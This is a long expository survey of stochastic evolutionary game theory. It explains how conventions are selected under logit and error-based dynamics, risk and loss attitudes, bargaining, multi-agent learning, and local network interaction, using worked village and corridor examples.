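When agents revise one at a time and make logit responses, an exact formula gives how often each state occurs. Young derives it from a potential function ρ, which assigns a number to each pair of actions. When one player alone changes action, ρ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. In the A/B game, switching from B to A against an A player gains 4, and switching from A to B against a B player gains 3, so ρ can be 4 when both play A, 3 when both play B, and 0 when they differ.

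Adding ρ over all pairs of villagers, weighted so that payoffs are still averages over partners, gives the potential of the whole village. For 100 villagers it is 200 at all-A, 150 at all-B and about 85 at the border between the basins. One can picture a landscape with two hills and a valley between them, in which best responses lead uphill and errors lead down. Young's theorem states that the long-run probability of each state s is

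μ(s) = e^(λρ(s)) / Σ e^(λρ(s′))

where the sum in the denominator covers all states s′. The village is thus e^(50λ) times as likely to be at all-A as at all-B, and with λ at 1 that is about 5 × 10^21. As λ grows, the state with the highest potential takes up nearly all the time, so it is the stochastically stable one.

The potential measures what each person would lose by deviating alone, not how well off people are. It leaves out any benefit people get from a partner's action regardless of what they do themselves. If the reward for digging together falls from 10 to 8, the potential of all-A drops to 100 while all-B stays at 150. The village then spends most of its time with everyone earning 3, although they could all be earning 8. Or suppose that a digging neighbour also waters one's own plot, which adds 5 whether one digs or not. Digging becomes much more valuable to the village, but the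 potential and the long-run odds stay the same.

Young's formula also adds any private liking for an action directly to the potential. If each villager's enjoyment of tending their own plot were worth an extra 0.6, the potential of all-B in the original game would rise by 60, to 210, and overtake that of all-A. A mild preference shared by everyone can therefore outweigh a collective gain more than ten times its size.

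### Errors that depend on the convention

All this relies on an assumption about errors that Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, attacked. Counting errors works only if they are about equally likely at both conventions. Their example is a game with the following payoffs:

| Own action | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 0 |
| Y | 4 | 6 |

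Everyone is better off at all-X than at all-Y, but Y is risk-dominant, by 10 to 8. About 40 per cent of the population must err to upset all-X, compared with about 60 per cent to upset all-Y, so the standard method selects Y.

Economists often describe these errors as experiments. Bergin and Lipman asked why people at all-X would experiment, since they already earn the highest payoff in the game. People at all-Y could still discover a higher payoff. Suppose a person errs with probability e near all-Y and only e^a near all-X. In a large population, X then becomes the stochastically stable convention whenever a is greater than 3/2. If e is 10 per cent and a is 2, the error rate near all-X is 1 per cent. In a population of 100, the forty particular people needed to upset all-X then err together with probability 10^−80, compared with 10^−60 for the sixty needed to upset all-Y, so all-X is much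 harder to upset.

Their more general theorem covers any long-run outcome that is possible without errors and any account of how errors affect the process. It shows that some set of small error rates, varying from state to state, will bring long-run behaviour arbitrarily close to that outcome. Adding errors therefore doesn't predict which outcome will last until someone explains where the errors come from. Bergin and Lipman wanted economists to supply a model of this, and did not claim that their own error rates were the right ones.

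The theorem depends on error rates approaching zero at different speeds. If the error rate at all-X were always one tenth of the rate at all-Y, the standard method would still select Y, because it applies only in the limit where errors vanish. Yet X would last longer as long as the error rate at all-Y was above about 1 per cent, and Y would last longer only below that. Real error rates may well be above this threshold, in which case the standard method selects the wrong convention.

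Van Damme and Weibull (2000) supplied one such model in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*. Their players can make mistakes less likely by making an effort, but eliminating them entirely would take more effort than it is worth. A sensible player makes more effort when a mistake would lose more. In the A/B game, a player who deviates loses 4 at all-A and 3 at all-B, so mistakes are rarer at all-A. A is also the risk-dominant action, because in symmetric games with two actions the risk-dominant action is the one with the larger loss from deviating. The risk-dominant convention therefore has both the larger basin of attraction and the rarer mistakes.

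With one of the cost functions that van Damme and Weibull use, the chance of a slip is δ/(δ + l), where l is the average loss from slipping and δ is the weight given to effort. If a slip means picking an action at random, l is 2 at all-A and 1.5 at all-B. For δ = 0.1 the chances are 4.8 and 6.3 per cent, and their ratio approaches 3/4 as δ falls towards zero. Both chances therefore fall to zero at the same rate, so the standard result still holds. Van Damme and Weibull prove this for a broad class of cost functions. They also give an example outside that class in which more than one state can be stochastically stable, although the risk-dominant equilibrium is still one of them. The argument about deeper basins does not carry over to games between people in different roles.

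*Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that the result follows from the assumption that players consider what they would lose by a mistake when they choose how careful to be, and not from the effort itself. This seems to be the real disagreement. In the game with X and Y, a player who makes a mistake loses 4 at all-X and 6 at all-Y, so people who fear losses are more careful at all-Y and stay there. People who experiment when they are dissatisfied look instead at their payoffs, which are 8 at all-X and 6 at all-Y, so they experiment more at all-Y. Van Damme and Weibull's reply is convincing for slips but leaves Bergin and Lipman's argument about deliberate experiments largely intact. Which description fits people better is an empirical question, and laboratory experiments have measured errors directly.

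People with more at stake may also gather more information before they act. Ille's *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions* extends adaptive play so that both the error rate and the sample size depend on the potential loss. This doesn't change which convention is selected in symmetric games, but it may in games with two roles, such as landlords and tenants. Large samples keep landlords from being misled by a few odd demands from tenants, whereas a low error rate among landlords means that tenants see fewer odd demands.

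A different choice rule can also change which convention lasts. Van Damme and Weibull mention work from 1996 by Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo, in which the payoff-dominant convention wins in the long run even if it is not risk-dominant. Agents in that work respond to other people's success by adopting the action that has done better on average, instead of working out a best response.

### How long the long run is

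A stochastically stable convention is the one that a population eventually settles on, though a large population can take a very long time to do so. The waiting times below come from the village model with a 10 per cent chance of taking the wrong action, which is a high error rate.

| Villagers | Errors to leave all-B | Average wait (rounds) | Errors to leave all-A | Average wait (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
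| 10 | 5 | 610 | 6 | 6,800 |
| 20 | 9 | 17,000 | 12 | 17 million |
| 50 | 22 | 1.9 billion | 29 | 1.3 × 10^16 |
| 100 | 43 | 9 × 10^16 | 58 | 3 × 10^31 |

Ten villagers who chose daily would leave all-B within two years on average, and in the long run would spend about 92 per cent of their time at all-A. A hundred villagers would take about 250 trillion years to leave all-B. For a group that large, the starting convention predicts behaviour far better than knowing which convention is stochastically stable. Groups switch much sooner if people respond mainly to a few neighbours, because a small cluster can then change first.

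More error also shortens the wait, but it may destroy the convention altogether. Ille notes that in adaptive play, if errors stay frequent and the two basins are of similar size, the population hovers around a mixture of both actions and never forms a convention. No transition between conventions then takes place, so counting errors does not describe the population's behavior.

In the village of 100 with logit responses, the B convention does not exist below a precision of λ = 0.87. At λ = 1 it exists but breaks down after each villager has reconsidered about 800 times on average. At λ = 2 the breakdown takes an average of more than 10^27 reconsiderations per villager. Unless the population is small or its contacts are local, people could live to see what the long-run theory describes only in a narrow range of λ.

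Young's survey emphasises features that appear before the limit is reached. Norms persist for long periods but change quickly once they begin to shift, because each person who switches gives others a reason to follow. Communities with little contact with one another may hold different norms even if they are otherwise alike. These predictions are less precise than a claim about which convention wins, but easier to compare with history.

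### Agents who think further ahead

All the agents so far respond to what others have just done, without considering what those others might do next. *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run* (Nax and Newton, 2022) examines whether more foresight would change which convention lasts. A level-1 player expects everyone else to repeat their last action. A level-2 player expects the others to be level 1, and so to respond to the current situation. A level-3 player expects the others to be level 2, and so on.

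In the short run this can make coordination worse. Suppose Alice is playing A, Bob is playing B, and both want to match. If they are level 1 and only one of them reconsiders, that person switches and they coordinate. If they are level 2, Alice stays at A because she expects Bob to switch to it, and Bob stays at B for the same reason. They stay mismatched because nothing in the rule corrects their mistaken expectations. One more step of reasoning would help, because a level-3 Alice expects Bob to stay at B, so she switches to B herself.

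Nax and Newton proved that the long-run selection is still the same at every level, even if players have different levels and those levels change at random. In the A/B game with λ at 1, a player who expects the partner to play A deviates to B 1.8 per cent of the time, and one who expects B deviates to A 4.7 per cent of the time. These rates depend only on what the player expects, so errors favour A even if the expectation is wrong. The result also extends to any network in which people choose between two technologies and want to match those who influence them. There, it is stochastically stable for everyone to adopt the risk-dominant technology.

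For games with more players or actions, the proof requires a stronger condition, generalised risk dominance. For any two situations such that every player chooses A in at least one of them, a player's payoffs from choosing A in both must add up to at least as much as the best payoffs from any other choice. With two players and two actions, this reduces to comparing 10 + 0 with 6 + 3. The result still holds if people expect everyone to join the majority or to imitate a friend, but it can fail if they expect everyone to adopt the least popular action.

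Again, the result concerns the limit. At λ = 1, a pair of level-2 players would fail to match about 40 per cent of the time, compared with under 3 per cent for level-1 players who revise one at a time. At λ = 5, the level-2 figure falls to about 1 per cent. So at modest precision, depth of reasoning greatly affects how well people coordinate, even though both pairs favour A.

Nax and Newton also review models in which foresight does affect which convention lasts. In these models people respond to samples of past play, and a clever player with a small sample may wrongly predict that the other side is about to change its behavior. If the player responds early to the predicted change, that response can cause a real shift to another convention.

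### When precision does harm

In a coordination game, more precise responses make a convention tighter. They can instead keep a population from settling when people want to do what others are not doing. If the corridor game is reversed so that people get 1 for differing from their partner, the only fixed point is an even split. But if everyone revises at the same time with λ at 3, a population with 93 per cent on the left moves to 7 per cent, then back to 93, and so on indefinitely, because everyone overreacts together. With λ below 2, the swings die out.

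Vaccination has some of this structure, since a vaccine is worth less to someone whose neighbours have all had it. Charalambous (2025), in *Regret, Uncertainty, and Bounded Rationality in Norm-Driven Decisions*, simulated 500 agents who decide before each epidemic season whether to vaccinate. The disease then spreads through a network where each agent has about six contacts. The agents make logit choices based on payoffs remembered from the last four seasons, adjusted for regret. In some runs they also consider their own moral views, what their peers do, and what they think their peers approve of.

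Without social norms, infections were lowest at intermediate precision. Very imprecise agents vaccinated haphazardly whatever the risk. Very precise ones swung between near-universal vaccination and free-riding on other people's, which led to repeated outbreaks. This explanation fits the reversed corridor game, and a shorter memory also made outbreaks larger, as expected if agents overreact to recent events. The exact location of the best precision is less reliable, because Charalambous chose the parameters from plausible ranges without fitting them to an epidemic. The listed costs, 1 for vaccination and 0.1 for infection, are also presumably swapped, since with them skipping the vaccine would always give a higher payoff.

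Adding social norms removed the swings among precise agents and generally reduced infections. Average vaccination hardly rose, but vaccinations were more evenly distributed, leaving fewer unprotected clusters where the disease could spread. The least precise agents sometimes did better by learning only from their own experience than by relying on their peers.

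## How attitudes to risk and loss change the outcome

The villagers so far have been indifferent between a sure 5 and an even chance of 10 or nothing, but most people would take the sure 5. In 2019 Nax and Newton worked out how such attitudes affect which convention is stochastically stable. Their agents still choose best responses, with occasional errors whose probability doesn't depend on how much payoff they lose. But before averaging over partners, the agents use a utility function to convert each payoff into a utility. They are risk-averse if the function is concave, meaning that each extra unit of payoff adds no more utility than the one before, and risk-seeking if it is convex.

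### A cautious village

Suppose the villagers in the A/B game value each payoff at its square root. The payoffs 10, 0, 6 and 3 become 3.16, 0, 2.45 and 1.73. Against a partner equally likely to do either, A now totals 3.16 and B totals 4.18, so B has become the risk-dominant convention. A is better by 0.71 against an A player and worse by 1.73 against a B player, which makes it the better choice only if

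0.71(1 − x) > 1.73x

or when fewer than 29 per cent of partners play B. The border used to be at 57 per cent.

In a village of 100, it now takes 30 simultaneous errors to leave all-A and 71 to leave all-B, compared with 58 and 43 before. The long-run convention therefore changes from all-A, with a payoff of 10, to all-B, with a payoff of 3. The same change occurs with logit errors, because deviating now reduces an agent's utility more at all-B than at all-A.

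In a small village, the change is large enough to matter within a lifetime. With the same 10 per cent error rate as before, ten square-root villagers take about 14 rounds on average to leave all-A, instead of 6,800, and 2.7 million rounds to leave all-B, instead of 610.

Villagers take little risk at all-A, because nearly every partner digs and the 10 is almost certain. The square root doesn't change their preference for all-A over all-B, because 10 is still better than 3. Their caution changes the outcome only when enough neighbours have stopped digging to make the next partner's choice uncertain. Each villager then sensibly goes back to their own plot, and the village ends up at all-B, where everyone is worse off.

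A milder curve would also have made B risk-dominant. If villagers value a payoff c at c^k, this happens once k falls below about 0.86, partly because A was only narrowly risk-dominant to begin with.

### Which conventions survive every attitude

An observer rarely knows the exact shape of people's utility functions. Nax and Newton therefore asked when A remains risk-dominant for every possible concave function. Let AB stand for the payoff from playing A against a B player, and likewise for the other three combinations. Their Proposition 1 gives two conditions, which are necessary and together sufficient:

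AA + AB > BA + BB

AB ≥ BA

The upper line is ordinary risk dominance. The lower line holds exactly when A is the maximin action, because the worst payoff in a coordination game always comes from failing to match.

Both conditions are necessary. A linear utility function is concave, so A must be risk-dominant when the payoffs are taken at face value. And if A has the worst payoff in the game, a concave utility function can be so steep below the second-worst payoff that the worst outcome outweighs all the others. In the A/B game the second-worst payoff is 3. If each unit below 3 counts ω times as much as a unit above it, A totals 7 − 3ω and B totals 3, so A stops being risk-dominant when ω exceeds 4/3.

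The proof that the conditions are sufficient has two cases. In the first, everyone following A also gives a higher payoff than everyone following B. A's better payoff is then higher than B's better payoff, and its worse payoff is at least as high as B's, so A has the higher average utility under any increasing utility function. In the second case, both of A's payoffs lie between B's two payoffs. A is then a narrower gamble with a higher average payoff, so no risk-averse person would prefer B. To prove this, Nax and Newton replace the part of the utility curve between A's two payoffs with a straight line. The new curve is still concave and has the same value at all four payoffs. A's average utility now equals the utility of its average payoff, while B's average utility is at most the utility of B's lower average payoff.

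Proposition 2 gives the corresponding result for convex functions. A remains risk-dominant under every convex function exactly when it is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant. If B had the highest payoff in the game, a convex function that rose steeply enough near the top would make that payoff outweigh the rest. If A has the highest payoff, then either A again beats B payoff for payoff, or A's payoffs lie on either side of B's and A is a wider gamble with a higher average, which risk-seekers prefer. The proof uses the same straight-line argument on the interval between B's payoffs.

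In the A/B game, A satisfies Proposition 2 but not Proposition 1, so risk-seeking can only help A, and risk aversion may defeat it. The table compares four ways of valuing the payoffs.

| Value of a payoff c | A's total | B's total | Border (share playing B) | Long-run convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 10 | 9 | 57% | A |
| Square root of c | 3.16 | 4.18 | 29% | B |
| Losses below 3 count double | 1 | 3 | 40% | B |
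| c squared | 100 | 45 | 88% | A |

All this takes the payoffs as fixed, whereas risk attitudes may also influence which games people choose to play.

### Reference points and loss dominance

Proposition 1 builds on earlier work on loss aversion. In *Prospect dynamics and loss dominance*, Sawa and Wu (2018) studied a population whose members compare the payoff from each action with a reference point when they reconsider what to do. They called these rules prospect dynamics, after prospect theory, and found that under them risk dominance alone does not guarantee that a convention prevails in the long run. They replaced it with loss dominance, which requires a strategy to be both risk-dominant and maximin. In coordination games with two actions, the state where everyone plays the loss-dominant strategy is the only stochastically stable one, for any degree of loss aversion and any reference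 points.

Neither action in the A/B game is loss-dominant, because A is risk-dominant and B is maximin. The outcome therefore depends on how loss-averse people are and on their reference point, the payoff below which they count a result as a loss. If losses count double, B is risk-dominant when the reference point is between 1 and 8, and otherwise A is. With a reference point of 0, no payoff is a loss, so loss aversion has no effect. With a reference point of 10, no payoff is a gain, so doubling the losses doubles every difference between A and B and changes no one's choice. Loss aversion therefore matters most for people who expect a middling payoff.

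The reference point may also move as people get used to what their neighbours earn. If villagers compare themselves with the village average, the reference point is 10 when everyone plays A and 3 when everyone plays B. With losses counting double, the border is again at 40 per cent and B prevails in the long run. Nax and Newton explain why such movement makes no difference to a strategy that is risk-dominant under the utility function at every state. When all errors are equally likely, an agent's choice depends only on which action looks better, not on how much better. If A is such a strategy, it is the better choice whenever at least half the population plays it, which is enough to give it the larger basin of attraction. The argument doesn't automatically carry over to logit agents, because their errors depend on how much better one action looks than the other, and a shifting reference point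 changes this.

Some conventions are robust to any attitude to risk or loss. If an action is both maximin and payoff-dominant, its best payoff exceeds the alternative's best and its worst exceeds the alternative's worst, and both comparisons hold under every increasing utility function. Sawa and Wu (2018), in *Reference-dependent preferences, super-dominance and stochastic stability*, call such an action super-dominant and prove that its convention is the only stochastically stable one under best responses with uniform errors.

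### Curvature or losses

Sawa and Wu attributed their result to loss aversion, but Nax and Newton argue that it does not depend on loss aversion in particular. In Sawa and Wu's main theorem, a loss-averse person's utility function consists of two straight lines, with the steeper one below the reference point. This function is concave wherever the reference point lies, so Proposition 1 covers it. The steep function that shows the maximin condition is necessary is also one of Sawa and Wu's, with the reference point at the second-worst payoff. Their theorem therefore follows directly, and the same conditions apply to people with no reference point, such as the square-root villagers.

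To separate the two explanations, Nax and Newton looked for agents who are loss-averse but not risk-averse throughout. They used full prospect theory, which assumes that people become less sensitive to each extra unit of gain or loss the further they are from the reference point. An outcome c above the reference point r is worth (c − r)^k, and one below it is worth −ω(r − c)^k, with k between 0 and 1. The curve is S-shaped, concave for gains and convex for losses, so people gamble to avoid a loss.

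In a game where A yields 6 against an A player and 5 against a B player, while B yields 1 and 8, A is loss-dominant because its payoffs total 11 to B's 9 and its worst payoff is 5 to B's 1. If everyone's reference point is 8, the highest payoff, playing A means a certain loss of 2 or 3, whereas playing B means a loss of either 7 or nothing. With k at 1/2, A totals −3.15ω and B totals −2.65ω, so B is risk-dominant and wins in the long run. The degree of loss aversion doesn't affect this result, because ω multiplies both totals.

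This seems to settle the mathematical question, but the reversal needs a strong curve. In this game B overtakes A only when k is below about 0.67, and Tversky and Kahneman estimated k at 0.88 in 1992. Sawa and Wu also proved that their result holds when k is close enough to 1, though the required closeness depends on the game.

For everyday conventions with little at stake, loss aversion may still be the more important source of the concavity that Proposition 1 requires. The square-root villagers were so cautious because the payoffs in the table were all they had. If each villager already owns 7 units and values total wealth at its square root, A is risk-dominant again. Any smooth utility curve is nearly straight over small stakes. The kink at the reference point doesn't flatten out, because loss-averse people judge changes rather than total wealth.

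### When dissatisfied people make the mistakes

A maximin convention can also prevail in a population that isn't risk-averse. The agents in *The evolution of conventions under condition-dependent mistakes*, by Bilancini and Boncinelli (2020), don't adjust payoffs for risk, but they make fewer errors after a good result than after a bad one. This models Bergin and Lipman's suggestion that satisfied people have little reason to experiment. Bilancini and Boncinelli also give a biological reason, which is that well-fed, healthy people probably make fewer mistakes.

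The result depends on how long partners stay together. Suppose digging yields 10 if the neighbour digs and 0 if not, while tending the plot always yields 3. Digging is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. If partners separate after fewer than 30 per cent of their meetings, one mistake can start a switch from either practice to the other, because the mistaken person's partner expects to meet them again and adapts. Digging prevails because people who earn 10 make that first mistake less often than people who earn 3.

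If everyone gets a new partner each time, a convention changes only after many mistakes accumulate. Mistakes can spread among diggers. When one stops digging, the next partner earns nothing and is likely to make a mistake too, which may leave another digger with nothing. In a village where everyone tends their own plot, a person who meets a stray digger still earns 3 and so is less likely to err. Abandoning the digging convention takes errors by 70 per cent of the population and abandoning plot-tending takes only 30 per cent, but errors among plot-tenders may be so much rarer that plot-tending still prevails. As a rough guide, if people who have just earned nothing err 10 per cent of the time, plot-tending prevails only if those who have just earned 3 err less than about 0.5 per cent of the time.

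When the probability of an error depends instead on how much payoff the agent would lose by it, the risk-dominant convention prevails no matter how often agents change partners. A population may therefore be at its maximin convention because its members change partners often and tend to experiment when things go badly, so finding it there is weak evidence that they dislike risk.

### Loss aversion in bargaining

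Many norms concern how to divide something, such as a harvest between a landlord and a tenant. Here too loss aversion can produce a different convention from the one ordinary bargaining theory predicts. Sawa (2021), in *A prospect theory Nash bargaining solution and its stochastic stability*, extends a model of Young's in which members of two populations meet in pairs and each demands a share. Both get what they asked for if the demands fit within the total, and nothing otherwise. People choose their demands by sampling past ones, with occasional errors.

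Sawa adds an outside option that each person can take instead of bargaining, and assumes that its value r becomes the person's reference point. This has two opposite effects. Someone whose share is only just above r feels each concession keenly and so resists it. But failing to agree now means losing r, and fear of that loss makes people settle for less. As the smallest unit of bargaining shrinks, the stochastically stable division approaches the one that maximises

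(u₁(x) − u₁(0)) × (u₂(v − x) − u₂(0))

where v is the total and x is the first person's share. With no outside options, this is the bargaining solution that Nash proposed in 1950, and similar people split equally. With an outside option, u(0) is negative and stands for the fear of ending up with nothing.

Suppose the landlord has no alternative, but the tenant could take a job elsewhere. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates of 0.88 for k and 2.25 for ω, the formula gives the tenant about 42 per cent of the harvest if the job is worth 10 per cent of it, but only about 37 per cent if the job is worth 30 per cent. Sawa shows that the tenant gets less than half for any job worth up to 49.94 per cent of the harvest. This prediction is surprising because a better alternative usually strengthens a bargainer. It relies on the tenant treating the forgone job as a loss while bargaining. Sawa acknowledges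 that people might instead judge the outcome against what they expected to get from the bargain, and leaves that case open.

### Risk aversion in machine learning

Computer scientists have introduced risk aversion into games for a different reason, to make equilibria easier to find. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn at the same time, and each one's rewards depend on what the others do. Nash equilibria are hard to compute even for two players, and programs may fail to learn them. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, show that the problem becomes easier if the players are both cautious and imprecise. Their risk-averse quantal response equilibrium is a quantal response equilibrium in which the players first adjust the payoffs for risk.

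One of the adjustments they consider gives an action the value

−(1/η) ln(average of e^(−η × payoff))

where η is the degree of risk aversion. In the A/B game, against a partner equally likely to do either, A is worth 3.80 and B 4.39 when η is 0.1, compared with plain averages of 5 and 4.5. An equivalent description is that the player imagines an adversary who can shift the partner's behaviour in a harmful direction but pays a penalty for moving it far. When the player considers A, the adversary makes the partner play B 73 per cent of the time instead of 50.

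Mazumdar and colleagues give a condition under which simple learning methods find such an equilibrium in any two-player game. For logit responses and one of their risk measures, it reduces to

λ₁λ₂ ≤ η₁η₂

so the players' precision must be low relative to their risk aversion. The payoffs don't appear at all. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, then proved that under related conditions, also independent of the payoffs, the equilibrium is unique and moves only gradually when the payoffs change.

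Having a unique equilibrium is an advantage for learning algorithms. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, a follow-up from 2026, lists uniqueness among the properties essential for stable learning. But a population whose game has only one equilibrium has no alternative conventions, so it can't suddenly change from one to another. In the corridor game, a unique equilibrium has to be the even split, so no rule about which side to take could form, however painful the collisions. The conditions that make these games easy to solve therefore exclude the arbitrary norms that Lewis and Hume wanted to explain.

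This is partly because players in these models dislike uncertainty about their partner but not the uncertainty they create by randomising. Someone who picks a side by tossing a coin has an even chance of matching whatever the other person does, and this counts as safe in the models, though a real pedestrian probably wouldn't see it that way. Mazumdar and colleagues need this assumption about randomising because an equilibrium may not exist if people also dislike their own randomness.

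They also report that the model, with parameters in the tractable range, reproduces average human play to within 1 per cent in 13 laboratory games. These are versions of matching pennies, in which one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, so there was no convention for the players to find. The close fit is weak evidence for the model, because each game yields only two average frequencies and the model has four adjustable parameters, two for each player.

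Zhang and Mazumdar's proof for the extension to games that continue indefinitely also requires players to discount the future by enough. How much they must discount it depends on two constants, one for how strongly the conditions hold and one for how sharply the risk penalty can change. If the constants are equal and each player has two actions, a reward in the next round can count for at most about 15 per cent of the same reward now.

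People and AI agents may also differ in their attitudes to risk and loss. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) models humans with prospect theory and AI agents as maximisers of expected payoff, and runs games between different combinations of the two. In the A/B game, a person and an AI agent modelled this way could fail to coordinate. If each is unsure what the other will do, a person with a reference point of 3 who counts losses double tends the plot and gets 6, while the AI agent digs alone and gets nothing.

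## Mixed populations and local interaction in theory

In the village of 100, any two people were equally likely to meet, and everyone had the same payoffs. Real people deal mostly with a few neighbours, relatives and colleagues, and their tastes differ. Local contact mainly changes how fast a population reaches the convention that the long-run theory selects. Differences between people can leave a norm intact, split a population between two norms, or result in some people never following the norm. The outcome depends on how people differ and on who meets whom.

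### A ring of neighbours

Suppose the villagers live in a circle and each plays the A/B game only with the two people next door, choosing one action for both. If one neighbour plays A and the other plays B, a villager gets 10 + 0 = 10 from playing A and 6 + 3 = 9 from playing B. A is therefore the better choice if at least one neighbour plays A.

If two adjacent villagers in an all-B village switch to A, each has the other as an A-neighbour, so both stay with A. The villagers on either side of them now have an A-neighbour too and switch, then the villagers beyond them, and in a village of 100 everyone plays A after 49 rounds. (A single A-player isn't enough if everyone revises at once, because she returns to B just as her neighbours move to A.) B cannot spread this way, because two adjacent B-players in an all-A village each still have an A-neighbour and so return to A. A longer run of B-players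 shrinks from both ends.

This largely removes the problem of extremely long waits. With an error rate of 1 per cent, a village of 100 in which everyone meets everyone would take more than 10^57 rounds on average to leave all-B. On the ring, two neighbours err together about once in 100 rounds. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that history largely determines behaviour in large populations that mix uniformly, whereas the long-run forces may well decide the outcome when people deal with small sets of neighbours.

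In *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, Weidenholzer (2010) gives the argument for the case of a ring on which each person interacts with k neighbours on either side. A cluster of k + 1 adjacent A-players is then certain to spread, and the expected wait does not grow with the population. Local interaction also weakens Bergin and Lipman's objection that the selected convention depends on how error rates vary between states. On a two-neighbour ring of 100 people, leaving all-A takes at least 50 errors, and this number grows with the size of the ring. Leaving all-B takes only one or two errors on a ring of any size. Even if people made errors much more rarely at all-B, A would still prevail on a large enough ring. In a survey, Sandholm compares three kinds of model said to predict a convention from any starting point, and judges only those with local interaction credible.

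The ring speeds up the spread of the risk-dominant convention, which need not be the better one. If joint digging pays 8 instead of 10, a villager with one neighbour of each kind earns 8 by playing A and 9 by playing B. Two adjacent B-players can then lead the whole village to switch to B, which cuts everyone's earnings from 8 to 3.

### How far an action can spread

Few real networks look like a ring. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, worked out how far an action can spread by best responses alone in any fixed network with an infinite population. People adopt the action once at least a share q of their neighbours have. In the A/B game, q is 3/7 for A and 4/7 for B. A network's contagion threshold is the highest q at which some finite group of initial adopters can spread the action to everyone.

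| Network | Neighbours per person | Contagion threshold | Can A spread from a small group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless line | 2 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Square grid, nearest neighbours | 4 | 1/4 | No |
| Square grid with diagonals | 8 | 3/8 | No |
| Square grid, up to two steps away | 24 | 5/12 | No |
| Square grid, up to three steps away | 48 | 7/16 | Yes |

On the grid with four neighbours, a two-by-two block of A-players surrounded by B-players neither grows nor shrinks. Each member of the block keeps playing A because two of its four neighbours do, and no B-player switches because none has more than one A-neighbour.

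B does not spread from a small group in any of these networks, and Morris proved that the threshold never exceeds 1/2 in any network. If it did, B could keep spreading even when each new adopter needed more links to adopters than to non-adopters. But each such switch reduces the number of links between adopters and non-adopters. That number starts as a finite whole number and can't fall forever, so the spread must stop.

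An action also stops spreading when it reaches a group whose members deal mostly with one another. Morris calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of their neighbours inside it. Suppose households of four stand in a line, and each person deals with the other three at home and with one person in each of the two adjoining households. Three of everyone's five contacts, or 60 per cent, are then at home. This exceeds both 3/7 and 4/7, so every household can keep either convention whatever the others do, and two conventions can coexist among people with identical tastes.

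Occasional errors make this kind of coexistence less secure. Morris cites Young's result that if everyone belongs to a small, close-knit group, the population moves quickly to the risk-dominant convention, even where contagion is impossible. Each group is small enough to switch through its own members' errors, so the convention doesn't need to spread from one group to another.

### Two groups with different favourites

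In this example, agents again meet at random, but 60 per cent prefer action X and 40 per cent prefer Y. An agent receives a payoff of 1 for matching its partner and a bonus b for playing its preferred action, whether or not the partner matches.

Suppose each group plays its own favourite. A member of the minority gets 0.4 + b from Y and would get 0.6 from X, so staying with Y is better if b is above 0.2. The majority has no reason to change at any b. If everyone plays X, a member of the minority gets 1 by conforming and b by deviating, so this is also a fixed point if b is below 1. Everyone playing Y is a fixed point under the same condition.

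| Bonus b | Norms that can last | Stochastically stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | All-X or all-Y | All-X |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | All-X, all-Y or split | All-X |
| 0.6 to 1 | All-X, all-Y or split | Split |
| Above 1 | Split | Split |

The last column comes from counting errors. With b at 0.3, the minority prefers X once more than 65 per cent of the population play it, and the majority prefers Y once fewer than 35 per cent play X. At the split, 60 per cent play X, so errors by about 5 per cent of the population can move everyone to X, while returning to the split takes errors by 35 per cent. Of the three possible norms, the stochastically stable one takes the fewest total errors to reach from the other two. For b between 0.2 and 1, the totals, as shares of the population, are 40 per cent for all-X, 60 per cent for all-Y and 1 − b for the split.

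The split can last even when both groups would do better if everyone played X. With b at 0.3, the majority averages 0.9 and the minority 0.7, whereas they would get 1.3 and 1 if everyone played X. But no member of the minority gains by switching alone. The minority is better off with the split than with the majority's norm only when b exceeds 0.6.

In *Competing conventions*, Neary (2012) analysed the Language Game, in which two groups prefer different actions and everyone meets everyone. Each group playing its preferred action is an equilibrium provided the smaller group's preferences are strong enough. In the long run, members of the same group always act alike. Which equilibrium is selected depends on the groups' sizes, the strength of their preferences and how quickly they adapt, none of which affects selection among identical agents. A group never loses by becoming relatively larger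 or quicker to adapt.

Lim and Neary (2016) use a version with groups of 11 and 9 in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*. Members of the smaller group value a match on their favourite action at 0.67 and a match on the other at 0.33. If each group plays its own favourite, a member of the smaller group has 8 partners playing that member's favourite and 11 playing the other. Playing the favourite then yields 5.36 and switching yields 3.63, so the smaller group keeps its favourite. If its members valued the two matches at 0.57 and 0.43, as the larger group does for its own favourite, the totals would be 4.56 and 4.73, and they would switch.

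Splits also become easier if people meet members of their own group more often. In the 60/40 example, suppose a share h of everyone's meetings is with their own group and the rest are random. The bonus needed for a split falls from 0.2 to 0.2 − 1.2h, which reaches zero when h is one sixth. Neary and Newton (2017), in *Heterogeneity in preferences and behavior in threshold models*, identify a class of networks in which differing preferences, however weak, nearly always lead to differing behaviour once the network is large enough.

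All this assumes that people act the same way towards everybody. If they could recognise a partner's group and act accordingly, the minority could keep Y among its own members at any value of b, and only the norm for meetings between the groups would be in dispute.

### Patches and regions

Helbing, Yu and colleagues (2014), in *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences*, simulated two such groups on a grid whose edges wrap around. Agents interacted with others within a certain distance, and in each round about 1 per cent changed their behaviour at random. When the groups were equal in size and following one's preference was worth half as much as matching another agent, the outcome depended on how many agents in each group started with their preferred behaviour. If half of each group did, both behaviours survived. If 90 per cent of one group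 did and only 40 per cent of the other, the first group's preferred behaviour became the norm for everyone.

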